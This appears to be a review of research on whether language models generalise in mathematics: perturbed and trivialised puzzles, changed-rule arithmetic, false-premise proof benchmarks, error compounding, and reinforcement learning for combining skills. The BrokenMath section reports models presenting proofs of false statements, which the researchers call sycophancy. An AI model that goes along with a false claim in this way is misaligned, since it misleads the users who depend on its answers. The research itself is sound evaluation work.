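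There is little evidence on the newest systems. The studies include GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but none of their successors, and each was given only some of the tests. No one has repeated the Alice variations or the original irrelevant clauses on all four models, so it is unclear whether the worst failures of 2024 have disappeared or only become rarer.

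## Do models notice when a small change calls for a different method?

Some edits make a model's usual method invalid, which surface changes do not, so they test whether the model checks that a method fits before using it. Models from 2024 and early 2025 made many more mistakes after such edits, sometimes because they carried over the old method and sometimes because the new problem was harder. The evidence on models from 2026 comes mainly from requests to prove false statements. On the August 2026 edition of one such test, the best model never claimed to have proved a false statement.

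### MATH-Perturb

Huang and colleagues altered 279 seed problems from level 5 of MATH, 164 from its training set and 115 from its test set. For each seed, the 12 annotators, PhD students with strong backgrounds in mathematics, wrote a simple variant that the original method still solves and a hard variant that it does not. A second annotator checked each answer, and the researchers rechecked every problem on which o1-mini disagreed with the answer key. They did not let any of the 18 models run code, because a brute-force search program easily solves many of the problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent for six of the models.

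| Model | Originals | Simple variants | Hard variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.27 | 94.98 | 78.49 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.47 | 91.04 | 78.14 |
| o1-preview | 87.81 | 87.81 | 72.40 |
| GPT-4o | 67.03 | 62.01 | 39.43 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.52 | 58.42 | 38.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.56 | 31.54 | 10.04 |

All 18 models did worse on the hard variants than on the originals. The drops reported in the paper's abstract, 16.49 points for o1-mini and 12.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, are measured from the simple variants. Measured from the originals, they are 15.78 and 14.33 points. The simple variants are the fairer baseline because the originals are public and models may have memorized their answers. Even ignoring the pairing of the problems, the standard error of o1-mini's 16.49-point drop is about 2.8 points, so the drop is far too large to be sampling error.

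A model that had memorised the MATH training set should lose more accuracy on variants of training problems than on variants of test problems. Llama 3.1 8B fits this pattern. Its accuracy fell by 34 points from original training problems to their hard variants, and by 16 points for test problems. MetaMath-13B, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 32% of the original training problems but only 7% of their simple variants, which is strong evidence that it had memorised particular problems. For o1-mini, the drop from originals to hard variants was 15 points on training problems and 17 on test problems, a difference well within chance. o1-mini may still have memorised problems, since the test set is also public and the model may have seen both sets.

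### Old methods in new problems

In one of the seed problems, ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give a presentation. The task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people from ten. Ten of these choices fill three consecutive seats, one for each person who could be in the middle, so the answer is 10/120 = 1/12.

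In the hard variant, the three people present in a specific order. The first presenter must sit next to the second, and the second next to the third. There are now 10 × 9 × 8 = 720 ordered choices. The second presenter must sit in the middle, so there are ten choices for that person and two for which neighbour goes first, or 10 × 2 = 20 in total. The answer is 20/720 = 1/36.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet noted correctly that all three must sit in consecutive seats, but it treated this as the whole condition, followed the original solution and answered 1/12. When Huang and colleagues repeated the problem 20 times, the model got it wrong 10 times, and three of those mistakes were of this kind.

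Another seed asks for all whole numbers n with ⌊n²/4⌋ − ⌊n/2⌋² = 2, where the brackets mean rounding down. The variant replaces the 4 and 2 in the denominators with 9 and 3, and asks only for the smallest n. The new equation has two solutions, 10 and 13. In 5 of 20 attempts, o1-mini solved it correctly but gave both solutions as its answer, missing only the word "smallest". It answered correctly in the other 15.

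Huang and colleagues count both mistakes as memorisation, which they define broadly to include misapplied techniques. They inspected 20 errors by hand and estimated that memorisation caused 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rest were ordinary failures, such as slips in algebra, missed cases and gaps in knowledge.

These estimates cover problems where a model failed the hard variant but had solved the original or the simple variant. o1-mini had 56 such problems. If 40% is right, memorisation made it fail about 22 of the 279 problems, which lowered its accuracy by 8 percentage points, roughly half of the total drop. But the sample is so small that even if all 20 inspected errors were o1-mini's, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 19% to 64%. The classification also depends on judgement, because someone who had never seen the original round-table problem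 could still overlook that the second presenter must sit in the middle.

Counting the wrong answers that match the original problem's answer requires no such judgement. On the hard variants, 9 of o1-mini's 60 wrong answers matched, as did 14 of GPT-4o's 169. None of o1-mini's 14 wrong answers on the simple variants did. The count misses cases where the old method produces a new wrong number, and it includes some coincidences. Huang and colleagues also compared the full responses and found almost no word-for-word repetition, so the models were not simply reproducing stored solutions.

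The researchers then put the original problem and its solution into the prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% on the simple variants and from 39% to 49% on the hard ones. o1-mini's accuracy on the hard variants did not change, because 24 answers went from wrong to right and 24 from right to wrong. Huang and colleagues attribute those new errors to the misleading example, but some must be ordinary variation, because o1-mini's answers to a single problem changed from one attempt to the next. With an unrelated example from the same subject, o1-mini scored 76%, slightly less than with the original solution.

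### Are the edited problems simply harder?

The hard variants need more advanced skills by design, and *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) also notes that these edits make the problems more complex. o1-mini might therefore fall from 95% to 78% on any set of problems this difficult. In the Putnam experiment by Hao and colleagues, for example, the relative loss halved when they kept only pairs of similar difficulty.

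A third version of each problem would separate the two effects. It would keep the logic of the hard variant but describe it in words that resemble no well-known problem. The accuracy gap then splits into two parts:

seed − variant = (seed − fresh version) + (fresh version − variant)

The first part reflects the difference in difficulty and any help a model gets from having seen the seed. The second part is the drop caused by a problem's resemblance to the seed. MATH-Perturb has no fresh versions, so its results cannot be divided this way.

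A wrong answer can also help show whether a model is reciting a familiar method. In the alphabetical word-counting problem, a model that answers 130 has probably used the old method, whereas one that answers 5 instead of the correct 6 has probably missed a case. A score that marks both only as wrong can't support a conclusion about recitation.

### Famous puzzles made trivial

Making the edited problem easier addresses the difficulty objection more directly. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) turned 97 well-known logic puzzles into "unpuzzles" by changing each just enough to make the answer obvious.

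In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour. Can all the chameleons end up the same colour? Every meeting leaves the difference between any two colour counts unchanged or changes it by 3. If only one colour remains, the other two counts are both zero, so their difference is zero. The differences at the start are 2, 2 and 4, none a multiple of 3, so the answer is no. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. The purple and yellow ones can now pair off, and after 15 meetings every chameleon is maroon.

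Another puzzle has 100 people walk past 100 closed lockers. The first opens every locker, the second closes every second one, the third changes the state of every third one, and so on, which leaves 10 open. In the unpuzzle, only the first two people walk past, so 50 lockers stay open. Gemini answered 10 for both versions.

Every model did worse on the easier versions. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 93.8% to 62.9% and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. Human markers found assumptions or steps from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. Of these 38, 22 had a wrong answer and were nearly identical to the original puzzle's solution, while six still had the right answer. In the chameleon puzzle, for example, o1 worked through the argument about multiples of 3 and concluded "yes" without mentioning that two colours could pair off.

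The study also includes fresh versions of 64 unpuzzles with short answers. Language models rewrote each one in a new setting with the same logic, and the researchers checked the results. For example, the chameleons became 31 Spurs, 31 Arsenal and 49 Chelsea fans, and when two fans of different teams meet, both switch to the third team. The table shows the accuracy (%) of six of the nine models on these 64 problems.

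| Model | Famous puzzle | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle in a fresh setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67 | 55 | 63 |
| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |

All nine models did better in the fresh setting, which Malek and colleagues take as evidence that familiar wording causes part of the failure. The size of that part varies considerably between models. GPT-4o recovered 19 of the 25 points it had lost, but o1 recovered only 9 of 27. Even without the famous wording, o1 still failed 41% of the supposedly obvious questions. It may still have recognised the old structure, or some of the answers may be less obvious than intended. o3 showed no loss on these 64 problems.

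The selection of problems probably exaggerates the effect. Annotators were instructed to check that large models still got an unpuzzle wrong, and to try another edit if the models got it right. A fresh version was acceptable only if the model that wrote it could also solve it. Since answers vary between attempts, this selection makes the unpuzzles look harder than they are and the fresh versions look easier. Even a model unaffected by the wording could therefore score higher on the fresh versions. The percentages also don't measure how often models fail on trivialised puzzles in general.

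### Could the model suspect a typing error?

In one famous puzzle, the solver must find the one counterfeit among 12 coins with three weighings. In the unpuzzle, all 12 coins are counterfeit, and the solver must identify them. A reader may reasonably suspect a mistake and answer the famous question instead. A suspected mistake is a less plausible explanation for the chameleons and the lockers, where the edited question looks normal.

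The fresh versions cannot show which explanation is right. A new setting removes both the familiar text and the reason to suspect an error, so both explanations predict better scores. The models' written solutions are more informative. A well-known puzzle describes Linda, a philosophy graduate who cares about social justice, and asks whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. The first is more likely, because two conditions together cannot be more probable than one alone.

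In the unpuzzle, the prompt includes the fact that Linda is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or to be active in the movement. The second option is now certain, but o1 explained the rule about two conditions and chose the bank teller. Its answer mentioned the "classic form" of the puzzle but included no hint that the question might contain a mistake. Adding a sentence to the prompt to say that the wording is deliberate would test the typing-error explanation directly. If the errors persisted, they would have to come from something else.

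### Arithmetic with changed rules

Researchers can also state a deliberate change as a new rule in the prompt. *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023) tested language models on two-digit addition in bases 8, 9, 11 and 16. In base 9, for example, 47 + 25 is 73. 7 plus 5 is twelve, which is one nine and three units, so the solver writes 3 and carries 1. A model that falls back on base 10 answers 72.

This design partly avoids the difficulty objection, because the steps are the same in every base. The researchers picked bases close to ten to keep the difficulty similar, and included both common ones (8 and 16) and uncommon ones (9 and 11) to see whether familiarity mattered. They also tested whether the models could give the next number in each base. If a model correctly gives 50 as the number after 48 in base nine but then adds incorrectly, it is failing to apply the rule rather than misunderstanding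 it.

Addition in base nine was one of 11 tasks with changed rules. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023) reports that GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 showed some abstract skill across these tasks but often relied on narrow procedures that did not transfer. Recent models can do much better with an unusual rule in the prompt, at least when the rule affects how the problem is written. GPT-5.4 lost little accuracy when Golikov and colleagues scrambled competition problems and explained how to decode them. But after decoding a problem, the model can use ordinary mathematics, whereas in base nine it must apply the new rule throughout the calculation.

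Some questions with changed premises have no single right answer. *Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses the question "Suppose 6 is a prime number. Then is 6 divisible by 2?" A model that accepts the premise should say no, because a prime is divisible only by 1 and itself. But a model could also object that the premise is false, since 6 is 2 × 3 in ordinary arithmetic. That objection is the desired response in a test of whether models notice false premises, but a failure in a test of whether they follow changed rules. The prompt therefore has to make clear whether the premise is a new rule or a claim to check.

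### Requests to prove false statements

In a false-premise test, the small change makes a true statement false, and the right response is to stop trying to prove it. *BrokenMath* (Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev, 2025) started with more than 600 problems from 2025 school competitions. GPT-5 mini used each problem's solution to write a plausible but false version, and 501 remained after a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist reviewed them all. One original problem asks for the difference between the largest and smallest possible areas of a hexagon. The false version asks the solver to prove that the difference is 40, which is incorrect.

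A model might take the false statement for a typing error, so the test does not count it as a failure if the model corrects the statement without saying so and proves the true version. A model fails only if it presents a proof of the false statement. GPT-5 did so in 28.5% of cases, Gemini 3 Pro in 33.1% and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 70.1%. Models that solved more of the original problems tended to fail less often, with a correlation of −0.68 across the 11 models.

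Difficulty matters here too. Among the problems that call for a proof, GPT-5 produced a "proof" of 47.2% of the false statements when it had failed to prove the original, and still did so for 20.8% when it had succeeded. An automatic marker decided which originals counted as solved, and its mistakes would make this comparison slightly less accurate.

Petrov and colleagues call the failure sycophancy, the tendency to go along with a user's mistaken belief. As evidence, they report that Qwen3-4B, one of the weaker models, attempted to prove the opposite of the false statements in 97.7% of cases when asked to. This shows that the model follows the instruction in either direction, but not that it had identified which statement was true. In another experiment, they made it look as if the model itself had proposed the false theorem. GPT-5 and GPT-OSS-120B were largely unaffected, but all the weaker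 models failed even more often. The error evidently doesn't depend on a user's belief, and the models may treat any statement they are told to prove as true.

Telling DeepSeek-V3.1 to check the statement before proving it lowered its failure rate by 34.4 percentage points. About half of its original failures therefore came from not checking for flaws it was able to detect.

Models often miss flaws even in problems that never had a correct version, so reciting a familiar solution cannot explain most of these failures. *Soohak* (Son, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 99 problems that mathematicians had submitted to a new benchmark and reviewers had rejected as contradictory, incomplete or without a unique answer. GLM-5, an open-weight model, did best, identifying the flaw in 49.5% of cases, followed by GPT-OSS-120B at 43.8%. GPT-5 scored 43.1%, Gemini 3 Pro 41.4% and Claude Opus 4.5 26.6%.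 The marking is strict, since a model gets no credit for stating a sensible missing assumption and solving the problem with it.

The models also noticed flaws inconsistently. GLM-5 found the flaw in at least one of three attempts on 73.7% of the problems, but its average was 49.5%. Skill at solving problems also did not guarantee skill at finding flaws. GLM-5 solved 9.6% of the benchmark's hardest well-posed problems, while Gemini 3 Pro solved 30.4%. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar mismatch in scientific tasks, where models with higher accuracy on unaltered tasks sometimes lost more accuracy on altered ones.

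The newest results come from BrokenArXiv, a monthly test that asks models to try to prove false claims from research mathematics. Early editions took true statements from the abstracts of new papers and altered them to make them false (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Benchmarks*). Since August 2026, the test has used claims that a recent paper refuted, such as disproved conjectures. One problem asks for a proof that, in some finite non-commutative group with an odd number of elements, two randomly chosen elements commute with probability exactly 1/17. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so a marker can spot the failure without checking the mathematics.

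On the August edition, GPT-6.1 Sol never claimed to have proved a false statement. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, sometimes did. The comparison with GPT-5's 28.5% on BrokenMath is loose, because the newer models could run code to look for counterexamples, and a request to "attempt to" prove something makes it easier to report failure. Avoiding a false proof is also a lower standard than noticing that the claim is false. A model can avoid a false proof by reporting only that it found no proof, which doesn't tell the user that the claim is wrong.

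## Do models extend and combine the skills they have learned?

A model that has learned a general method should be able to use it on larger problems than those in training, and a model that has learned two methods separately should be able to combine them. Models from 2025 could solve somewhat larger problems, but their accuracy fell towards zero as the problems kept growing, sometimes much faster than accumulated small errors would explain. Reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills, mainly when some of the training problems require combining them. Models have improved least on problems that need a new strategy. Much of this evidence comes from puzzles, string tasks and short programs, because they let researchers control what a model practises.

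### How errors accumulate over many steps

Suppose a solution takes n steps, a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps are independent. The solution is right only if every step is right, so the chance of success is pⁿ. With p = 0.99, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time. With p = 0.999, it succeeds 90% of the time. A model that makes a tenth as many errors per step can complete roughly ten times as many steps with the same chance of success.

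Success falls especially steeply when the number of steps grows quickly with the size of the problem. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves. If the chance of getting each move right is p = 0.99, the success rate would be 73% with 5 disks (31 moves), 28% with 7 disks (127 moves) and 8% with 8 disks (255 moves).

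The assumption that one wrong step ruins the solution does not hold if the model can correct its mistakes. Let p be the probability that a step is right at first, c the share of wrong steps that the model later repairs, and f the share of right steps that it changes to wrong ones. The probability that a step ends up right is then p(1 − f) + (1 − p)c. With p = 0.99, c = 0.9 and f = 0, this probability is 0.999, and success over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But if the model also changes 1% of its right steps to wrong ones, the success rate is 33%, lower than the 37% without self-correction.

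The steps may not be independent either. If half of a model's attempts have p = 1 and the other half have p = 0.98, the average reliability is still 0.99, but 57% of 100-step chains succeed. Such variation between attempts raises success on long problems above the curve for independent steps.

If a model solves a share s of 20-step problems, it should solve about s² of 40-step problems with the same kind of steps. A much lower share would show that the steps become less reliable in longer problems. The model might lose track of earlier results, encounter unfamiliar cases or skip steps, and the comparison alone doesn't show which.

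### Accuracy on larger OMEGA problems

Sun and colleagues gave OMEGA problems to four models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Each model answered 100 problems per complexity level. Accuracy fell from near 100% to about zero as the level rose, although the solutions would have fitted within the models' output limits. OMEGA's levels mostly measure the size of a problem, not its number of steps, so these results cannot be compared directly with pⁿ.

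Extra attempts helped only on the easier levels. On problems about distributing letters among containers, raising k from 1 to 32 brought pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct, close to 100% at low levels, but pass@k stayed at zero at level 6. If each attempt had even a 1% chance of success, pass@32 would be about 27%, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The level-6 problem is not especially large, since a program that stores and reuses the answers to smaller subproblems has to track only 36 states.

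DeepSeek-R1 sometimes found the right answer and then abandoned it. Sun and colleagues used o4-mini to label R1's chains of thought and found this in about 38% of wrong responses at level 1, with similar shares at higher levels. In other wrong responses, R1 went from one wrong answer to another without reaching the right one. Abandoning right answers lowered accuracy only slightly on easy problems. If a model is right 95% of the time, 38% of its errors is about two problems in a hundred. Some of the abandoned answers may also have been guesses that R1 had no good reason to keep, since a long chain of thought that tries several small whole numbers will often include the correct one.

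Even when R1 was right, it often found the answer early and kept checking for up to 3,000 more tokens in algebra. Its wrong responses were longer than its right ones at every level.

Sun and colleagues then looked for the source of the errors in problems about the rank of a matrix, which is the largest number of rows that can be chosen so that none is a combination of the others. The standard way to find it is a long but routine series of row operations. In R1's wrong responses, calculation fell from about 65% of the chain of thought at level 1 to under 40% at level 7, while guesses about the answer took up more of it. The calculations R1 did carry out were more accurate at higher levels. The researchers conclude that part of the drop in accuracy comes from R1 avoiding long calculations, not from arithmetic mistakes.

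Sampling only wrong responses weakens this conclusion. R1 rarely fails at level 1, and when it does, a calculation error is a likely reason. At level 7 it fails often, so even responses with careful arithmetic can end up in the sample. Calculations in wrong responses could therefore look more accurate at higher levels even if R1's arithmetic had not improved. A better test would be to make the model complete every row operation and see whether its accuracy recovered.

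### Reinforcement learning along OMEGA's three axes

To test whether training could extend these limits, Sun and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. For the exploratory axis, they trained it only on problems at complexity levels 1 and 2. On logic puzzles, where the model started at 30%, accuracy rose by 61 percentage points in distribution and 53 points out of distribution. In geometry, it rose by 31 points in distribution but only 8 points out of distribution. The researchers suggest that pretraining had included too little geometry for the model to find good strategies by trial and error.

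Training on harder problems did not always improve accuracy at the next level of difficulty. For greatest common divisors, training on levels 1 and 2 raised accuracy at level 3 from 6% to 10%, but training on levels 1 to 4 left accuracy at level 5 at 3%.

In the compositional tests, accuracy often rose substantially on the skills practised separately. On rotated polygons, for example, it rose from 13% by nearly 70 percentage points. But accuracy on most problems that combined skills rose by 6 points or less, and it did not improve on those that combined greatest common divisors with polynomial roots.

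Some of the individual skills were still weak after training. Accuracy on pattern-matching problems rose only from 6% to 22%, and a model can hardly do better on problems that depend on that skill. But Sun and colleagues report that combinations also failed when the model had mastered both skills. Accuracy on the two best pairs rose by 7.5 and 15 points, and most of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced one of the skills with a related one.

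Accuracy on problems that needed a new strategy mostly stayed near zero. It rose by 10 points in one setting, but the model was still using the old method and succeeded only on simple variants where that method happened to work. In the matrix-rank setting, accuracy rose by 56 points on the type of problem used in training but fell from 70% to 40% on the new-strategy problems. Training had strengthened the familiar method at the expense of one the model could already use.

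### New maps and longer routes

In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network that language models use, to find the shortest route between two points on a grid with some connections blocked. They trained the models from scratch, so they knew exactly what the training had covered.

The models first learned from random walks how points connect on all the maps, including the test maps. They then learned shortest routes on one map only. They wrote each route as a series of compass directions, without a chain of thought. On the test maps, they found over 90% of the shortest routes that were within the lengths seen in training. Their accuracy fell sharply on longer routes, even on the map where they had learned shortest routes.

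Tong and colleagues split each long route into halves short enough to fall within the training range and asked for each half separately. The table gives success rates in per cent.

| | Routes of 21–30 steps | Routes of 31–40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Average for one half | 92.0 | 89.3 |
| Both halves correct | 84.6 | 79.6 |
| Full route correct | 77.4 | 53.0 |
| Full route correct, when both halves are | 81.1 | 58.9 |

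The halves behave like independent steps, since 0.893² is 0.797, almost exactly the rate at which both are correct. If solving the full route required only solving both halves, the models should solve about 80% of the longest group, but they solved 53%. The drop here is clearly larger than accumulated errors would produce, and Tong and colleagues call the extra loss recursive instability.

The choice of training data had the largest effect. When the number of training examples was small and fixed, models reached 94% success on new maps if every example used a different question, and 82% if the examples gave 32 solutions to each of fewer questions. Including more of the map's points in the questions raised the highest accuracy the models could reach, but pairing each point with more than a few destinations added little.

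None of this helped with longer routes, but success on 30-step routes rose to nearly 90% when about 1% of the training data consisted of routes slightly longer than 30 steps. Routes of 22 or 24 steps helped little even in large numbers, and routes of 80 steps made the results worse. Because the slightly longer routes put 30 steps within the range of training lengths, the improvement does not show that the models had learned a rule for routes of any length.

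Reinforcement learning made training more stable. Models trained with it maintained their accuracy over many passes through the data, while models that kept training on worked examples soon overfitted. But the models trained with reinforcement learning never did better than the best model trained on worked examples, either on new maps or on longer routes.

Using more computation at answer time, by sampling ten routes and keeping the shortest, raised accuracy at every length, but accuracy still fell as routes grew longer. Models trained with reinforcement learning gained less from this, possibly because their ten attempts were more alike.

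The advice about data also held in a small test on real mathematics problems. Tong and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on about 1,000 worked solutions to problems about gains. Its accuracy rose from 70% to 82% when the problems covered as many different sets of operations as possible, but only to 72% when the training data had fewer problems with ten solutions each. The test did not include longer problems. The route models had no chance to check their work, so their failures may be weak evidence about reasoning models that do.

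### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Reasoning models showed a similar collapse in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a widely discussed paper from Apple. Models were tested on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step: the Tower of Hanoi, swapping two groups of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and ferrying actors and their agents across a river. In the river puzzle, an actor could not be left with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent was also present. Each model made 25 attempts at each size, and a simulator checked every move.

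On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and used fewer tokens. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, but accuracy fell to zero for both kinds on large ones. Near the size where this happened, the reasoning models started to write shorter chains of thought even though they had plenty of tokens left.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply drafted mostly by Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the models' failures on the design of the test. At about 10 tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens fits the 12-disk solution but not the 13-disk one. In a rerun posted on Twitter, a model stopped listing moves to avoid making the answer too long. More seriously, the river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, so the models had scored zero on impossible problems.

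Shojaee and colleagues dropped both groups of puzzles in a revised version, but the collapse remained. Most models failed at the Tower of Hanoi with fewer than nine disks and at the river puzzle with only three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Lawsen accepts that these failures come well before the token limit but argues that the models chose to stop early. However, with eight disks, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255. Choosing to shorten the list of moves would not explain an error that early.

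An early first error is consistent with a constant error rate. If each move is correct with probability p = 0.98, half of all attempts go wrong by move 35, however long the full solution is. Comparing puzzle sizes is more informative. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the five-disk puzzle almost every time. If its success rate was 94%, it got each move right with a probability of about 0.998, and at that rate it should have solved the eight-disk puzzle 60% of the time. Its actual success rate was close to zero. Its moves were therefore less reliable in the larger puzzle, unless it had memorized the five-disk solution or could check the shorter list of moves more thoroughly.

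Another experiment in the paper is weaker than it appears. To test whether randomness in the output caused the collapse, Shojaee and colleagues ran DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes the randomness, and the model still collapsed. But each size of the Tower of Hanoi is a single problem, so all 25 attempts should give essentially the same answer. The result also doesn't show whether errors compounded, because a model can make errors at a steady rate without any randomness.

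In the other experiment, the prompt included an algorithm for solving the puzzle, and accuracy hardly changed. Shojaee and colleagues interpret this as a failure to follow the steps the models were given. The models probably already knew the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi. For the checkers puzzle, the prompt described a search that tries each possible move and backtracks from dead ends. Carrying out this search can take far more work than writing down the solution.

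Lawsen asked several models, including Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5, for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens, though Lawsen ran too few trials for precise figures. The program is a standard textbook example, so their success may reflect recall more than reasoning. Still, it shows that a model can give a correct method yet be unable to carry it out step by step for hundreds of moves. The collapse on the Tower of Hanoi is therefore a failure of execution. The river puzzle is different because its solution is short but hard to find.

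### Can reinforcement learning teach new skills?

Sceptics argue that reinforcement learning only makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. Their main evidence is that the same model before this training often catches up with the trained one when both get enough attempts. Shojaee and colleagues saw this on MATH problems, but on medium-sized puzzles the reasoning models stayed ahead.

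Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, tested the claim with functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f reverses a string and g writes it twice, g(f(abc)) is cbacba. A model first learned the individual functions and was then trained on combinations of them with reinforcement learning. It then solved combinations it had not practised, including some with more than two functions. This ability also carried over to a different task, as long as the model already knew the individual skills for that task. Training on the same data by next-token prediction had none of these effects.

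Whether the model learned to combine skills depended on the kind of training. Yuan and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on single functions made the model better at those functions but not at combining them. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used the same functions and also found that reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved results on unseen combinations.

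*Composition-RL* (2026) applied the idea to ordinary mathematics by joining problems so that the answer to one becomes a number in the next. It reports that a 4-billion-parameter model trained on pairs solved 69% of three-problem chains, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a 30-billion-parameter model, the figures were 78% and 58%. By the pⁿ formula, the smaller model's gain matches a rise from 74% to 89% in its accuracy on each problem in the chain. The model may have become better at carrying results from one problem to the next or more accurate on each problem, and either would be useful.

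In the Countdown game, a player combines given numbers into an expression that equals a target. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models trained with reinforcement learning could generalize to problems with more numbers than they had trained on and to new shapes of expression. The models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones. They still had trouble when the nesting was on the right, as in a − (b − (c − d)), perhaps because they have to write the first number before working out the rest.

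*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* studied a model that learned simple rules for rewriting symbols and whose pretraining data was fully known. After reinforcement learning, the model solved new problems that the pretrained model rarely solved even with many more attempts. Fine-tuning the model on its own correct attempts helped at first, but the gains levelled off.

The clearest case of a model learning a new algorithm comes from DELTA, a programming benchmark by several of the researchers who built OMEGA. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) describes a small programming language invented for the benchmark, used to sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. In one group of problems, which includes accepting only tapes that contain a given sequence of colours, Qwen3-4B failed all 128 attempts at each problem before training. After training, it solved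 every test problem.

Ordinary reinforcement learning had failed on these problems because no attempt earned a reward, so the researchers began by giving partial credit for each test that a program passed. Later, they rewarded only fully correct programs. For about 450 steps after the switch, fewer than 1% of the programs were correct. Then accuracy suddenly rose to nearly 100%. The method did not work on a harder type of problem, where partial credit rose slightly but the model never produced a full solution.

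### Why the training results differ

He, Li and colleagues (2026) make the most direct comparison of training on separate and combined skills in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*. They trained copies of Qwen3-4B either on single operations, such as inserting a number into a list, or on sequences of 5 to 10 operations, and tested both copies on sequences of up to 30. Training on sequences improved performance on both sequences and single operations, while training on single operations hardly improved performance on sequences. When a task required working along several branches and then merging the results, the score of the copy trained on single operations fell almost to zero. That copy performed the single operations nearly perfectly, so a lack of basic skill can't explain the failure.

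He and colleagues point to compounding errors and a shift in the inputs. Each operation in a sequence starts from the previous result, and training on single operations may never include such starting points. The copy trained on sequences also did worse as the branching problems grew, so training in combining skills did not remove the effect of size.

OMEGA's compositional training resembles the single-operation condition, while Yuan and colleagues included combinations in training. This difference may explain much of the apparent conflict between their results. The table shows the training used for the main results.

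| Study | Practice in reinforcement learning | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, OMEGA | Two mathematical skills, separately | Problems that need both | Little or no gain in most cases |
| Yuan and colleagues | Combined string functions | New and longer combinations | Clear gain |
| He and colleagues | Single operations | Sequences of operations | Little or no gain |
| He and colleagues | Sequences of 5–10 operations | Sequences of up to 30 | Clear gain, shrinking with length |
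| Tong and colleagues | Shortest routes | Longer routes | No better than training on examples |
| Sun and colleagues, DELTA | Single features of a physics simulation | Simulations that need two | From near zero to 60–70% |

The DELTA result in the last row doesn't fit this explanation, since the model practised only single features and still combined them. Its task was to write a program that simulates balls bouncing inside moving or rotating boxes. The researchers argue that a programmer can combine such features by joining sections of code, while OMEGA's problems require a new line of reasoning. The computer also runs the finished program, so the model doesn't have to keep track of intermediate results itself. The model still failed when a problem needed a new strategy, and its accuracy stayed near zero on special cases such as perfectly periodic motion.

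Whether a model can adopt another strategy may depend on what it learned earlier. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught three versions of a small Qwen model to solve arithmetic problems with relabelled numbers. One worked forwards from the start, one worked backwards from the result, and one chose between the two strategies at random. After reinforcement learning on longer problems, the version that knew both strategies reached at least 95% accuracy, while the forward-only version levelled off at about 60% and the backward-only version at about 50%. Reinforcement learning taught the version with both strategies which one suited which problem, but it did not teach the other two the strategy they lacked.

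That would explain why accuracy on OMEGA's new-strategy problems stayed near zero, because a reward for correct answers can't reinforce an approach the model never tries. In DELTA, partial credit overcame this for one type of problem. Partial credit is harder to give in mathematics, because a half-finished derivation is harder to score than a program that passes half its tests.

Reinforcement learning also adds less when good worked examples are easy to produce. Tong and colleagues could compute every shortest route exactly, which they give as one reason why training on examples did at least as well as reinforcement learning. In an experiment by He and colleagues, who could also generate perfect worked solutions, models trained with reinforcement learning still did better on longer problems than models trained on examples. The models in He's experiment wrote out their steps before answering,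 while the route models did not, which may explain the difference.

### Results for newer models

The published OMEGA results stop at o4-mini, from April 2025, and the puzzle results in *The Illusion of Thinking* stop at o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so neither shows how large a problem current models can handle. The training experiments mostly use models with at most 8 billion parameters, which makes them better evidence of how training works than of the limits of the best systems.

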